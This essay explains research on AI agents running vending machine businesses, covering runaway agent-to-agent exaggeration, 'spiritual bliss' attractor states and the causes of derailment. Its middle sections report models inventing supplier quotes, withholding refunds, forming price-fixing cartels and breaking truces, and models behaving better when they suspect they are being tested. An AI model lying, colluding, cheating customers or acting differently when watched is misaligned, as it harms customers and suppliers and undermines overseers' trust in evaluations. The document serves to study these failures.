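The manager wrote the published passage to itself, so another agent's reply can't be the whole cause. Andon Labs found that such language grows over time as models interact with themselves and with each other. It was often strongest between agents, who consistently wrote wordier and less professional messages to each other than to customers. In extreme cases, urgency led the agents to stop using their tools efficiently. Notes can prolong the problem, because an agent that rereads its note about an apocalypse brings the alarming language back into its context window even after the original messages have left it.

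Andon Labs saw no agent take power-seeking actions to match the talk of empires. The agents looked for new markets and customers, as a business would, but none refused to be shut down or tried to collect sensitive information from customers. This is fairly good evidence that the talk did not reflect actual plans. It is weaker evidence about agents with more freedom, because people still had to approve these agents' purchases. The monitoring was also limited, because Andon Labs relied on AI monitors for much of the agents' internal traffic, and its real-time monitors processed only a small window of messages at once. Andon Labs still considers the language dangerous because it could cause a serious misunderstanding.

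### From a gym card to an empire

A milder exchange in the same report shows how the language builds up. It began when a customer suggested that the shop sell gym membership cards.

| Who | What they wrote | New information | What grew |
|---|---|---|---|
| Customer | The shop could stock gym membership cards | A product idea | |
| Operations agent | It would research a partnership and have a proposal within two hours. The idea "could generate $500+ monthly recurring with zero risk" | A plan to look up contacts and prices | A suggestion became a "breakthrough idea" with an income |
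| Manager agent | The $500 a month meant "EMPIRE TRANSFORMATION" | None | A possible income became a transformation, and a promised proposal became proof of "systematic excellence" |

The operations agent was still planning to look up prices when it gave the $500 figure, so the figure was probably a guess. The manager dropped the word "could" and restated the guess as fact. This would have looked to the operations agent like confirmation from its boss, though the manager had no information of its own.

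A more useful manager would have turned the conversation back to prices and customers by asking how many cards the shop would have to sell. At a profit of $5 per card, for example, it would need to sell 100 a month to make $500, which is a lot for one office.

The transcendence conversation and the gym exchange follow the same loop. One agent makes an enthusiastic claim. The other has been trained to be agreeable and has nothing to check the claim against, so it repeats the claim in slightly stronger words. Those words are now in both agents' context windows, and the next message builds on them. Neither agent brings up an invoice or a complaint that would dampen the enthusiasm, and nothing ends the conversation, because even a goodbye can get a reply. Agents can also amplify each other's alarm in this way.

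The exaggeration in each reply can be small. If every message were 10% stronger than the one before, the language would be about twice as strong after seven replies and nearly ten times as strong after 24. If every message were 10% weaker, less than a tenth of the original strength would be left after 24. Nobody can measure enthusiasm this precisely, but small changes add up in the same way, so a habit that is harmless in one reply to a customer can lead to extreme exaggeration when two agents message each other overnight.

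### The "spiritual bliss" conversations

Anthropic had already seen something similar in tests that didn't involve a shop. For the Claude 4 system card of May 2025, it had two copies of Claude Opus 4 talk to each other with minimal instructions, such as "You have complete freedom". In 90% to 100% of the conversations, the copies quickly began to discuss consciousness or their own existence. They then thanked each other profusely, and by the thirtieth turn most conversations had turned to cosmic unity, often with Sanskrit, emoji or silence.

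Across 200 of these 30-turn conversations, the word "eternal" appeared an average of 54 times per conversation. One conversation contained 2,725 spiral emoji. Anthropic called the pattern a "spiritual bliss" attractor state, meaning one that conversations tend to settle into from different starting points. It reported that it had not trained the model to do this.

Scott Alexander describes a similar loop in *The Claude Bliss Attractor* (2025). He argues that Claude's training made it "kind of a hippie", and that when it talks to itself, each reply slightly strengthens a tendency that would be hard to notice in a single answer.

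Two other results in the system card suggest that the setting matters. Copies that could end the conversation did so after about seven turns, usually after thanking each other but before reaching the blissful state. In automated safety tests, where the model had a specific task or role, it reached that state within 50 turns in only about 13% of cases. In one of those cases, it began by planning a criminal network with darknet nodes and ended with lines about a "gateless gate".

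Anthropic repeated the experiment with newer models for the Claude Mythos Preview system card, again with 200 conversations of 30 turns per model. The typical endings changed from one model generation to the next.

| Model talking to itself | A common ending | Share of conversations |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.1 | Affirmations in capitals, infinity symbols, celebratory emoji | 32% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | Single emoji sent back and forth | 57% |
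| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | Single emoji sent back and forth | 66% |
| Claude Mythos Preview | Coherent but circular talk about being unable to finish | 55% |

The ending with capitals and infinity symbols, which closely resembles Seymour's message, no longer appeared from the 4.5 generation onward. Anthropic credits firmer instructions with stopping Seymour and Claudius's night-time conversations, but the two agents' switch from Sonnet 4 to Sonnet 4.5 may also have helped.

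Some models from other companies show the same pattern as Claude. *Worldviews in Large Language Models* (Lopez-Sola, Chandaria and Laukkonen, 2026) tested seven models, each in five 60-message conversations with a copy of itself. Claude Sonnet 4.5, Qwen3 235B, Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite and DeepSeek V4 Flash reached the blissful state before the halfway point and stayed there. Grok 4.3, GPT-4.1 nano and Claude Haiku 4.5 mostly did not.

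The result for Sonnet 4.5 seems to contradict Anthropic's, but the two studies probably counted different things. Anthropic counted loud celebration, while Lopez-Sola and colleagues also counted quiet endings, such as Sonnet 4.5's message about "profound gratitude and peaceful silence". They also used Sonnet 4.5 itself to classify the finished conversations. Whether newer Claude models still have the problem depends partly on whether quiet endings count as bliss. The distinction hardly matters for a shop, because neither kind of message helps it make sales.

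### Shared training or an empty conversation?

Seymour and Claudius ran on the same model, with the same tendencies, and had long stretches with little to do. Either the shared tendencies or the idle time could explain their conversations, and there is evidence for both.

Different models drift in different directions under the same conditions, which suggests that training influences the drift. *models have some pretty funny attractor states*, a post from the research programme MATS, describes several models that each talked to a copy of themselves for 30 turns. GPT-5.2 designed ever more detailed systems and checklists, while Grok's messages turned into word salad.

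The author also tested OLMo, a family of open models, at different stages of training. At one early stage, every pair repeated polite assistant phrases word for word. At a later stage, four of the five conversations became meditative, with messages such as "Just being. Together." This is better evidence than a comparison between different companies' models, because the OLMo models were much more alike. However, conversations between the finished versions had no single typical ending.

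The best evidence that having nothing to discuss contributes to bliss comes from Lopez-Sola and colleagues' extra tests of DeepSeek V4 Flash. All five conversations that opened with "Hello!" ended in bliss, but none of the three that opened with an arithmetic problem did. The model and its instructions were the same in both cases, so training alone can't easily explain the difference, though eight conversations is a very small sample.

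Having a topic isn't always enough, though. In the MATS experiment, two copies of GPT-5.2 asked to talk about climbing ended up repeating that grades are local. A climber who read the discussions told one commenter that the copies sounded like people who had "read a lot about climbing but have never actually done it". They had no new climbing experiences to report, whereas an arithmetic problem would have given them something to work out in the next message.

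These results suggest that training largely determines where a conversation drifts, and that a lack of new information lets it drift that far. Seymour and Claudius also had a topic, since they were supposed to be running a shop, but at night they may have had few new orders or complaints to discuss.

### Mixing models and adding people

If shared habits are the main problem, pairing two different models should help. Ko and Geiping (2026) tested this in *Attractor States Emerge in Multi-Turn LLM Conversations* with 20-turn debates on 20 controversial topics. They first had each model debate itself, which showed the style it tended to settle into, and then paired it with other models.

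On a scale where 0 is a model's own usual endpoint and 1 is its partner's, Claude Haiku 4.5 moved to only 0.27 on average, while GPT-4.1 nano moved to 0.67. Partners can therefore influence each other unequally, with a model that shifts little pulling a more easily influenced one towards its own style. Gemini Flash Lite, GPT-4o mini and Qwen 3.5 all made their partners more flattering, which would be a drawback in a manager for Claudius.

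The MATS pairing of Claude Sonnet 4.5 with Grok 4.1 went no better. The two models invented a colour called "synchroil" and wrote a covenant to honour it. Claude eventually pointed out that they were stuck in a pattern and suggested stopping, which is mildly encouraging, but they still finished by swapping wave symbols.

One commenter on the post measured repetition by compressing the conversation files, since repetitive text compresses better. Files from mixed pairs shrank by a factor of 3 to 4, while nearly all those from matching pairs shrank by a factor of 9 or more. This suggests that mixed pairs repeat themselves much less. The commenter called the method crude, and it doesn't account for file length, which also affects compression. It also can't detect a conversation that is about synchroil but doesn't repeat itself.

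Giving one agent the role of a customer doesn't solve the problem either, because a simulated customer can invent new topics but has no real order to place. When one copy of Grok played an office worker who needed help with a spreadsheet, the two agents moved on to fantasy football and video games and were soon writing in capitals.

A human in the conversation can bring in facts, but only if they choose to. During its "Happy Hour" credit sale, the Claude Sonnet 4 agent also offered a customer a Tesla Cybertruck for $1, with "LEGENDARY business impact". The human customers reading its messages had good reason to encourage it. Then someone asked whether the offer was financially viable. The agent estimated that the goods would cost about $493,345 and bring in $40, asked Andon Labs for guidance and eventually cancelled the orders.

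Researchers could separate these causes by running a shop with matching and mixed pairs of agents, with and without a person who answers at night. If the mixed pairs didn't escalate when left alone, shared training would be the main problem. If both kinds of pair escalated until a person gave them new information, switching to a different manager model would help little. In the payment crisis, the manager learned only that nobody had answered, and a short message saying when the refunds would go out might have been enough to stop it from escalating.

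## Deliberate misconduct and how it differs from derailment

By 2026, the strongest models could usually keep a simulated vending machine business going for a full year. Andon Labs' reports on these models now largely describe them lying to suppliers, fixing prices and refusing refunds. The agents that do these things mostly know how their business is doing.

### A year in Vending-Bench 2

Vending-Bench 2 keeps the $500 start and the $2 daily fee of the original, but a full run takes 3,000 to 6,000 messages. It includes dishonest suppliers, late deliveries and refund demands, which Andon Labs based on its experience with real vending machines. Even trusted suppliers can go out of business. The instructions tell the agent that it will get no help from its company and that only its bank balance at the end of the year counts.

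Claude Opus 5 led the ranking in July 2026 with an average of $11,181.87 over five runs, TechFeed reported. GPT-6 Astra later reached $15,514.70, and by mid-November Gemini 4 Carbon led with $16,484.21, according to 新智元's *AI开售货机一年 Claude猜考场排第12* (2026), a Chinese report on Andon Labs' results. The models still have a lot of room to improve, since Epoch AI cites an Andon Labs estimate that a strong human strategy could make about $63,000.

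Much of the misconduct occurs in the competitive version, Vending-Bench Arena, where agents can also trade and send each other money. They know their rivals are AI agents, but human pseudonyms hide which model runs which machine.

### Unpaid refunds, invented quotes and cartels

Claude Opus 4.6, which averaged about $8,018 on its own, offered a customer a $3.50 refund but didn't pay it. It considered the risk of bad reviews but decided that handling the refund would take too much time, and the business magazine Inc. quotes its reasoning that "every dollar matters". In its review of the year, it listed "Refund Avoidance" as a strategy that had saved hundreds of dollars, according to the website Claude World.

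Opus 4.6 also told a supplier that it was a loyal customer ordering more than 500 units a month exclusively from them. It had in fact bought from competitors, but the claim got it a 40% price cut.

Several later models invented quotes from other suppliers. Andon Labs' *Opus 5.5, GPT-6 Sol and Grok 4.7 on Vending-Bench* (2026) describes how Claude Opus 5.5 asked a supplier to lower its price per soda from $1.35 to $1.00, and the supplier refused. Thirteen steps later, Opus 5.5 told a competing supplier that it was already paying $1.00, and the new supplier matched that price. In another run, it multiplied the prices it had really paid by about 0.79 and presented the results as its previous distributor's prices.

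Claude Fable 5 was the only model to start price-fixing in five Arena runs against Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5. Andon Labs then ran other business simulations, in which Fable 5 formed cartels in 9 of 12 runs and Opus 4.8 in 4 of 12. With so few runs, a gap at least this large would occur by chance about one time in ten if the two models were equally inclined to form cartels. Fable 5 also sent other agents about six times as many emails as Opus 4.8 did, which gave it more opportunities to collude, but the share of its emails that proposed coordination was also more than double Opus 4.8's.

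Fable 5's misconduct was deliberate. It wrote that price-fixing was "unethical and illegal, even in a simulation", but later in the same run it considered a deal that could pass as "market stabilization". It refused to commit insurance fraud, even when Andon Labs tried to get it to. Andon Labs speculates that the model avoids what is easy to detect rather than what does the most harm. It may also have refused because fraud is a more familiar crime than price-fixing and has fewer respectable-sounding names.

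Opus 5 proposed or joined a cartel in all six of its Arena games. It also broke 11 truces with its rivals, compared with two for GPT-5.6 Sol and one for Kimi K3, according to TechRepublic's *Claude Opus 5 Vending Test Shows Profit-Driven AI Risks* (2026). Breaking a price-fixing deal lowers prices for customers, so the broken truces show bad faith towards the other agents more than harm to the public. Opus 5 had noted that price-fixing could violate the Sherman Act, the main American antitrust law, but later proposed price floors and a division of products.

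In the Arena, a model has a strong reason to deceive and hardly any reason not to, so Anthropic's description of Opus 5 as the least deceptive of its recent models may hold only in Anthropic's own tests. The management sent an automatic reply to complaints and took no action. In one run, Opus 5 reasoned that ignoring refund emails would save money and tokens because there was no clear penalty.

### Right about the facts

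In a derailment, the agent is wrong about its business and loses money, which defeats its own goal. Claude 3.5 Sonnet, for instance, wrongly believed that its business had closed. Opus 4.6 knew that a customer was waiting for a $3.50 refund and that not paying might have consequences, but it kept the money because that served its goal. A reminder of the facts might have put Sonnet back to work, but Opus 4.6 already knew the facts when it withheld the refund.

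Telling a lie from a mistake is harder. Andon Labs points out that models misremember prices all the time, so it counts a false statement as a lie only if the true figure was in the model's context window or if the model's reasoning shows that it made the number up on purpose. The reasoning test is strong, but the context test is weaker because the delivery failures show that agents can overlook facts in their context.

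Grok 4.7 is a borderline example. It asked a wholesaler charging $2.55 whether it could match $2.45. Two steps later, it told another supplier that the first was charging $2.45. This may well have been a bluff, but Grok could also have confused a price it had requested with one it had been offered, much as earlier agents treated an expected delivery as a completed one. Its notes are stronger evidence of deliberate misconduct, because they included a policy of hiding duplicate shipments from suppliers.

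Like a false belief, a policy can last because the agent keeps rereading its own note.

### The model that behaved better and earned less

Claude Opus 4.8's results seemed to show that good behaviour hurt business performance. Andon Labs' *Opus 4.8 on Vending-Bench* (2026) found that the model showed none of the lying or power-seeking of its recent predecessors and did less price-fixing, but performed much worse than Opus 4.7. It sent about thirty times as much money to fraudulent wholesalers, including more than $9,000 in one run for a "membership". It also accepted prices about twice as high as those Opus 4.7 negotiated and often left its vending machine mostly empty.

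Honesty can explain only some of this. An agent that won't invent a quote from a rival supplier may have to pay more for its cola, but it can be honest without paying $9,000 to a swindler or leaving its machine empty.

Andon Labs suspects that Opus 4.8 did worse than Opus 4.7 because it used too much reasoning. At its maximum reasoning setting, it used about five times as many reasoning tokens as Opus 4.7, so its context window filled up sooner and the harness replaced its history with a summary more than twice as often. It did much better at a lower setting, though still worse than Opus 4.7. It also rewrote the same strategy document about 100 times per run and kept overlapping notes under names such as "biz_state" and "BUSINESS_STATE". This resembles a loop, but the agent kept trading, so it is better described as bad management than derailment.

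Comparing more models makes the supposed price of honesty look even less certain.

| Model | Average balance when alone | Claims to suppliers | Price-fixing in the Arena |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | $7,524 | Cited prices matched reality | Never accepted an offer |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | $8,018 | Invented quotes | Organised a cartel |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | $9,235 | Invented quotes | Refused about 30 times |
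| Grok 4.7 | $10,537 | False quotes | None |
| Claude Opus 5 | $11,182 | Invented quotes | In all six games |
| GPT-6 Sol | $14,428 | Invented quotes | None |

GPT-6 Astra, which never lied by Andon Labs' count, earned more than all of them. Paying refunds doesn't seem to cost much either. Over six Arena games, Opus 5 paid its customers a total of $8.54 and GPT-5.6 Sol paid $655, TechRepublic reports. Sol still won, despite paying about $108 more per game. The models differ in many other ways, so the comparison can't show how much lying earns, but it does show that a model can do very well without lying.

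Opus 4.8's better conduct also had a weak basis, because an agent that behaves well for fear of a penalty may stop once it decides there isn't one. When it turned down a cartel, it tended to reason that collusion was risky and "probably against the rules", whereas the older Claude Sonnet 4.5 had written about ethics and integrity. In another case, Opus 4.8 asked itself whether it could get reported for collusion, found no rule against it, agreed to the deal and raised its main drink prices by about 34%.

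### "Part of the simulation anyway"

Fable 5 is the hardest case to classify. It reasoned that it could skip a payment because "customers are part of the simulation anyway". It was right, since no customer existed and the money would have stayed in its account. This wasn't derailment, because there was no false belief, and one could argue that it wasn't misconduct either, because there was nobody to cheat.

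In a real shop, the same thought would be a false belief about the most basic fact of the business. The agent might keep selling and seem merely dishonest, and only its reasoning would show that it thought its customers were imaginary. If it then decided that deliveries and wages didn't matter either, it would have derailed, because it would be abandoning its task.

The agent can't easily tell whether its business is real or simulated, because both reach it as text. A real shop can also look fake, as Claudius's did with its pretend wholesaler. Claude Haiku 4.5 apparently treated a real police form as an exercise.

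If Fable 5 refuses to pay a real customer, it cheats a person, which is much worse than losing some simulated money by paying a simulated one. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) quotes Anthropic's constitution for Claude, which advises the model "to behave as if the consequences may be real".

Simulation awareness also makes the test results harder to interpret. Fable 5 may have behaved worse than it would in a real shop, because it thought nobody could get hurt. Other models may behave better when they think someone is watching. In *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, peralice (2026) gave Claude Fable 5.2 a task with a tempting shortcut, and the model cheated in 34% of attempts. When the prompt included a line saying the task was part of a benchmark of agent behaviour, it cheated in 7%. The rate for its predecessor, Fable 5.1, fell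 only from 57% to 53%. This was a quick experiment on a single task, and peralice calls the findings very tentative.

Anthropic's audits suggest that such awareness is common. In 43% of the audit transcripts for Mythos 5.2, a sibling of Fable 5.2, and 32% of those for Opus 5, the model's internal activity linked a suspicion of being tested to a choice it made. As cheema points out, Anthropic gives little or no estimate of how much this improves or worsens the model's behaviour.

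Fable 5.2's suspicion that its world was artificial may even have cost it money in Vending-Bench 2. The model recalled from the original paper that each product had a price elasticity, a reference price and a base level of sales. It also believed, largely correctly, that a supplier's bankruptcy was staged and that complaints were test questions. Yet 新智元 reports that it finished twelfth, with $9,628.48, because it placed only small orders, bargained weakly and had trouble remembering things. Andon Labs thinks that its reluctance to take risks explains only part of the result.

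### What a good average can hide

A high average doesn't mean every run went well. Four runs at $13,625 and one at $500 average $11,000, the same as five runs at $11,000.

The leaderboard's margins of error rule out the worst version of this for the leading models, in which a run fails in its first weeks and stays stuck, as Sonnet did in 2025. Opus 5's margin is $2,094. Even if that is a standard error, the usual measure that allows the most spread, none of its five runs can be more than four times that amount below the average. Its worst run must have ended with at least about $2,800. By the same calculation, every run by the ten models that led the table in September ended with at least $2,100, over four times the starting money.

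A derailment late in the year would be much harder to spot. An agent that had $9,000 at the end of August and then wrongly decided that its business was closed would lose only the $2 daily fee, at most $244 by the end of December, and would still beat most models. Andon Labs observed that the best models use their tools steadily all year, which is some evidence against late derailment, because an agent that has given up makes few useful calls. But steady tool use doesn't rule it out, since an agent that spends its days emailing imaginary executives is also using its tools.

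Rare derailments could also be missing from the sample. If a model derailed in one run out of ten, five runs would have a 59% chance of including no derailment, but an owner with hundreds of shops would see dozens of them.

Weaker recent models still fail badly. Grok 4.3, the model that got stuck on one announcement at its radio station, lost nearly all its starting money in Vending-Bench 2, finishing with an average of $35. The average alone doesn't show whether it derailed or traded terribly, and Opus 4.8's scams show that an agent can lose a lot of money while staying on task.

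Good results in the simulation haven't yet carried over to businesses that agents invent. In Andon Labs' *Make Me a Million-Bench*, models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google come up with their own business ideas and try to make a profit in the real world. In December 2026, the 15 businesses on its page, including one that sells same-day funeral programmes, had made 12 sales and lost $2,742 in total. Nothing in those figures suggests derailment. Agents have to find customers for a new website, whereas the simulated vending machine comes with passing customers.

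## Tests of what causes derailment

Researchers have blamed derailment on overfull context windows, small errors that add up, models copying their own mistakes, financial pressure, and training that makes models eager to please. Several experiments provide evidence about these explanations. The original Vending-Bench is useful because it ran each model through the same business several times.

Backlund and Petersson report the following results. The last two columns are averages over each model's runs.

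| Player | Average final net worth | Worst run | Fewest units sold in a run | Day sales stopped | Day the window filled |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | $2,217.93 | $476.00 | 0 | 102 | 51 |
| o3-mini | $906.86 | $369.05 | 0 | 86 | 52 |
| Human, one run | $844.05 | $844.05 | 344 | Still selling on day 67 | Not applicable |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | $594.02 | $439.20 | 0 | 35 | 33 |
| GPT-4o mini | $582.33 | $420.50 | 65 | 71 | 57 |
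| Gemini 1.5 Flash | $571.85 | $476.00 | 0 | 15 | 9 |
| Claude 3.5 Haiku | $373.36 | $264.00 | 0 | 8 | 32 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | $338.08 | $157.25 | 0 | 50 | 47 |
| GPT-4o | $335.46 | $265.65 | 108 | 65 | 50 |
| Gemini 2.0 Pro | $273.70 | $273.70 | 118 | 25 | 111 |

Six of the nine models had at least one run in which they sold nothing. On average, every model stopped selling before its run ended, with Sonnet stopping after 82% of the run and Haiku after 13%.

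Net worth is a poor measure of derailment, because an agent that does nothing loses only $2 a day. Sonnet's lowest net worth, $476, is higher than GPT-4o's average, even though it apparently comes from the run in which Sonnet wrote to the FBI.

One of the five runs of Gemini 1.5 Flash made a good profit, while the other four failed within days without a sale. The instructions, the fee and the window size were the same in all five, so they can't explain the difference by themselves. Something that varied between runs, such as how the model reacted to its first problem, must have mattered too.

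### A full context window

Long inputs are a plausible cause of derailment. Chroma's *Context Rot* (2025) tested 18 models and found that they became less reliable as their input grew, even on simple tasks. In Latent Space's June 2026 podcast interview, *Reality*, Axel Backlund called this almost the main lesson of the first Vending-Bench and said that very full context windows "crashed the models, sort of".

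Vending-Bench, a paper by Backlund and Petersson, argues against the idea that agents collapse because their context window fills up. If that were the cause, sales should stop at around the time the window fills. But Sonnet kept selling for an average of 51 days after its window filled, and Haiku stopped 24 days before. Across the nine models, the correlation between the day the window filled and the day sales stopped was 0.167, where 0 means no linear relationship and 1 a perfect one.

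That number depends heavily on one model. Gemini 2.0 Pro stopped selling on day 25, but its window didn't fill until day 111. The same calculation gives a correlation of 0.81 for the other eight models. Gemini 2.0 Pro's average and worst results are also identical, for both net worth and units sold, which suggests that the table includes only one run instead of five.

A correlation of 0.81 wouldn't show that full windows cause collapse. The day the window fills and the day the agent collapses both depend on how much the agent writes and does per simulated day. An agent that sends many messages a day fills its window earlier and also reaches the 2,000-message limit in fewer days.

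Changing the size of the context window is a better test. Backlund and Petersson ran GPT-4o mini with windows of 10,000, 30,000 and 60,000 tokens, and the agents with larger windows did worse. This fits Chroma's finding that longer inputs make models less reliable, but the agents with the smallest window got worse over time too.

These results rule out growing length as the only cause. Once the window is full, old text drops out as new text comes in, so the input stays the same length, yet many runs failed weeks later. Lost facts could still be a cause. A supplier's address might drop out long after the window first filled, and the agent would run into trouble only when it next needed the address. The window test is mild evidence against lost facts as the main cause for GPT-4o mini, since the agents that lost old text soonest did best. Lost facts also can't easily explain the mistakes about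 delivery dates, which began with emails only a few days old. But Luna's forgotten handbook shows that they do matter in a real shop.

### Errors that add up

Perhaps long tasks fail simply because they offer so many chances to make a mistake. If an agent gets each step right with probability p, and its errors are independent, it completes n steps without a mistake with probability pⁿ. An agent that is right on 99.9% of steps has about a 13.5% chance of completing 2,000 steps without a mistake (0.999²⁰⁰⁰). At 99.99%, the chance is about 82%.

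*The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* rearranges the formula to find how many steps an agent can manage with a given chance of success, s, which is ln(s)/ln(p). For a 50% chance, this gives about 693 steps at 99.9% accuracy per step and 6,931 at 99.99%. An improvement that would barely show in a short test can therefore make an agent reliable for ten times as long, which may partly explain why newer models get through a whole simulated year.

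The formula assumes that the agent never corrects itself, so a single error ruins the task. But an agent running a vending machine business can recover from some errors. If it gives the order to restock too early, it loses a few hours of sales and can give the order again in the afternoon.

The assumption of independent errors doesn't fit the derailed runs either. If errors were independent, an agent that makes one error in 1,000 steps would almost certainly get the next step right after a failed restock. Even if it were wrong half the time, it would make ten errors in a row only about once in 1,000 tries. The agent running on o3-mini wrote roughly 650 useless replies in a row. Its first mistake must have made further mistakes far more likely.

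A slightly better model also includes the agent's chance of recovering. At each step, an agent that is on task goes off task with probability 0.001, and one that is off task returns with probability r. In the long run, the agent spends 0.001/(0.001 + r) of its steps off task, which is about 0.2% if r is 0.5 and half if r is 0.001. Two agents that are equally likely to go off task can therefore spend very different amounts of time there, depending on how quickly they recover.

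Some evidence from tasks other than running vending machines suggests that agents recover poorly from errors. *ReflectPO* (2026) examines runs by Qwen3-8B, a small open model, on two tests of multi-step tool use. At least one explicit error occurred in 79% of the runs on one test and 96% on the other, and the model had limited ability to recover without help. *The Long-Horizon Task Mirage* (2026) likewise describes agents that patch individual problems without rechecking the early assumption behind them.

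### Self-conditioning

*The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* tested whether errors make further errors more likely. The researchers chose a task that needs no planning or outside knowledge. They gave each model a dictionary in which common five-letter words stood for whole numbers from −99 to 99. On each turn, the model received a word and had to look up its number and add it to a running total.

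The first group of models tested answered without reasoning first. All but the smallest almost always got the first turn right, but the best of them, Qwen3-32B, had less than a 50% chance of getting through 15 turns without a mistake.

The researchers then replaced the models' earlier answers with a history in which a chosen share of the answers were wrong, and measured accuracy on turn 100. They counted an answer as correct if the model added the new number properly, even if the total it started from was wrong. For example, if the total should have been 40 but the history gave it as 43, a model that added 10 and answered 53 was still marked correct. A drop in accuracy therefore meant that the models were making new mistakes, not just carrying an old one forward.

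Even when the history contained no errors, accuracy was somewhat lower on turn 100 than on turn 1, so length alone had an effect. Accuracy fell further as the share of wrong answers in the history rose, which is self-conditioning. Three very large models, Kimi K2, DeepSeek-V3 and Qwen3-235B, were almost perfect after an error-free history, but errors in the history still made them less accurate. Using a larger model therefore mostly removed the effect of length, at least over 100 turns, but did not prevent self-conditioning.

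Reasoning removed the effect. Qwen3 models that reasoned before each answer were about as accurate after an entirely wrong history as after a correct one. Their reasoning didn't refer to their earlier answers, so they may have avoided the effect by working out each turn from scratch.

The researchers also read failed runs from three more realistic tests. They estimated that about 20% of the failures on GAIA, a set of research questions, resembled self-conditioning. The share was 33% in WebShop, a simulated online shop, and 48% in ALFWorld, a text simulation of household tasks. Unlike the results of the addition experiment, these estimates depend on the researchers' judgement of what went wrong.

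Later work found that reasoning doesn't always help this much. In *Contextual Drag*, Cheng, Zhu and colleagues (2026) gave 11 reasoning models difficult problems with one or two wrong solutions, and told them to check those solutions before writing their own. Performance typically fell by 10% to 20%. On one set of competition maths problems, a single wrong solution cut the accuracy of GPT-OSS-20B from 52% to 18%, while Gemini 3 Pro stayed at 99%. Telling the models that the solution was wrong didn't remove the effect. On a number puzzle, the models' new attempts still had much the same structure as the wrong solution.

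The two results are easier to reconcile if past errors matter mainly when a model has to use its history. In the addition task, a reasoning model needed only the last total and the next word, so it could ignore whether its old answers were right. Cheng and colleagues made the models read the wrong solutions closely. A shop agent also has to read its history, because it finds its orders, prices and promises there, and it can't ignore the errors without ignoring those too.

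Reasoning can still help an agent recover. *Amplified Does Not Mean Predictive* (2026) reports that on tasks needing step-by-step work, reasoning models recovered from detected failures two to three times as often as ordinary models. But on a set of visual puzzles they still recovered from only 23% of failures, and on one logic test the ordinary models recovered more often. So it is not so surprising that o3-mini, a reasoning model, got stuck.

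Repetition makes the problem worse. In *Pigeonholing*, Nam, Chidambaram and colleagues (2026) put wrong answers into models' earlier replies or into the user's suggestions, and nobody pointed out the error. The performance of strong models, including Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, fell by 38% in maths and 40% in coding. In smaller models, performance fell by at least another 14% as the number of repeated mistakes rose from one to five. Haiku repeated its accusation far more than five times, in a new email to its supplier every day, though its context window can't have held all of those emails.

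Wang, An and colleagues (2026), in *The Cost of Failure*, came closest to testing this in a working agent. In ALFWorld, Qwen3-8B completed 40% of tasks when its history contained no failed actions, and 7% when failures and their error messages took up at least 40% of the text. That comparison alone doesn't show that the failures in the history caused the drop, because harder tasks lead to both more failed actions and less success.

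The researchers stopped the agent partway through a task and inserted either failed actions that changed nothing in the simulated house or, for comparison, neutral turns of the same length. The agent then continued from the same situation with the same number of actions left. The table gives the change in success, in percentage points, when they did this a quarter of the way through.

| Turns inserted | Failed actions | Neutral text | Difference |
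|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | −4.7 | −0.9 | −3.8 |
| 2 | −5.7 | −3.8 | −1.9 |
| 3 | −8.2 | −5.6 | −2.6 |

Failed actions did more harm than neutral text every time, and the results halfway through a task were similar. But with three inserted turns, the extra text alone caused about two thirds of the loss, so this experiment also supports the idea that length matters. Deleting two existing failures raised success by 14 to 20 points, but that gain is harder to interpret because deletion also shortens the text and was only possible in runs that already had failures.

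Self-conditioning is therefore real, but an effect of two to four points can't explain hundreds of refusals to work. The inserted turns were also much milder than what Sonnet had in its history. A failed attempt to open one drawer is little evidence about the next, but a statement that the business is legally dead is a reason to stop acting altogether. A closer test would insert a false conclusion of that kind into the history of a shop agent that was working normally and count how often the agent checked it.

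### Fees and starting money

Many of the alarmed messages in Vending-Bench were about money, so the daily fee might have caused the agents to derail. Backlund and Petersson tested this with GPT-4o mini, in five runs per setting, and compared units sold.

Removing the $2 fee didn't increase sales. Without it, the agent seemed to get stuck in loops of waiting for the next day instead of trying to sell anything. An agent can therefore get stuck in a loop without financial pressure, and a little pressure may even keep it working.

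With a daily fee of $5, every run ended before day 100. This could happen without derailment, because the fee alone uses up the starting $500 in 100 days. Starting with $100 reduced sales considerably, because the agent had less time to place its first order before the money ran out. Starting with $2,500 increased sales slightly, but the results varied too much for a firm conclusion.

Five runs per setting can reveal only very large effects. If a change cut derailed runs from four in five to two in five, chance alone would produce a drop at least that large about one time in four. Units sold is also the wrong measure of alarm, because an agent that panics and one that waits quietly can both sell nothing.

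Sonnet reported the fee as theft, but it had already begun to derail. The tests in which Gemma became frustrated after repeated rejection are better evidence that pressure changes a model's tone, and the pressure in those tests came from failure rather than money.

### Training to be helpful

Andon Labs thinks its agents' training as chatbots explains much of their poor business performance. In the *Latent Space* interview, Petersson said that the first Claudius was supposed to act like an entrepreneur, who might wait to stock a requested product until five other people wanted it too. Instead, it got whatever anyone asked for, as an assistant would.

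This explains the discounts and giveaways well, and it also fits the invented pricing team and safety report. When a customer pretending to have a $1 million budget asked an agent for new language-processing algorithms, the agent wrote an email to MIT about licensing some, but a human reviewer stopped it. One agent created a board of directors and made a trusted customer the chairman.

Petersson suspects that the same training made Seymour and Claudius agree with each other. As they talked for hours, their own messages took up more and more of their context windows, and he thinks they drifted back towards the helpful assistants they are "deep down". This hypothesis fits their approval of refunds better than their talk of eternal transcendence, since that talk didn't help anyone.

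A wish to please can't explain the mistakes about deliveries, because no customer had asked the Vending-Bench agents to believe that their goods had arrived. It explains Haiku's threats even less. It also doesn't explain a mistake by GPT-5.5, which replaced Gemini at the Stockholm café around June 2026. When Andon Labs asked about the opening hours, the agent analysed its sales and concluded that the current hours were best because it had no sales outside them, even though the café had never been open at other times.

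The change of model at the café suggests that the tendency to give things away depends on training. When Mona ran on Gemini, it told a customer who claimed to have a 99% discount how to get the baristas to apply it. Petersson said in a 2026 conference talk that GPT-5.5 was much harder to manipulate. It also refused a free item to an influencer who offered to advertise the café to 17,000 followers, a deal Petersson thought might have been worth accepting.

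In the same talk, he linked Claude Opus 4.8's poor results in Vending-Bench 2 to Anthropic's decision to drop some training meant to teach business skills. But Andon Labs has also blamed the model's heavy use of reasoning. Neither explanation has much support without a comparison to a version of Opus 4.8 that differs in only one of these ways.

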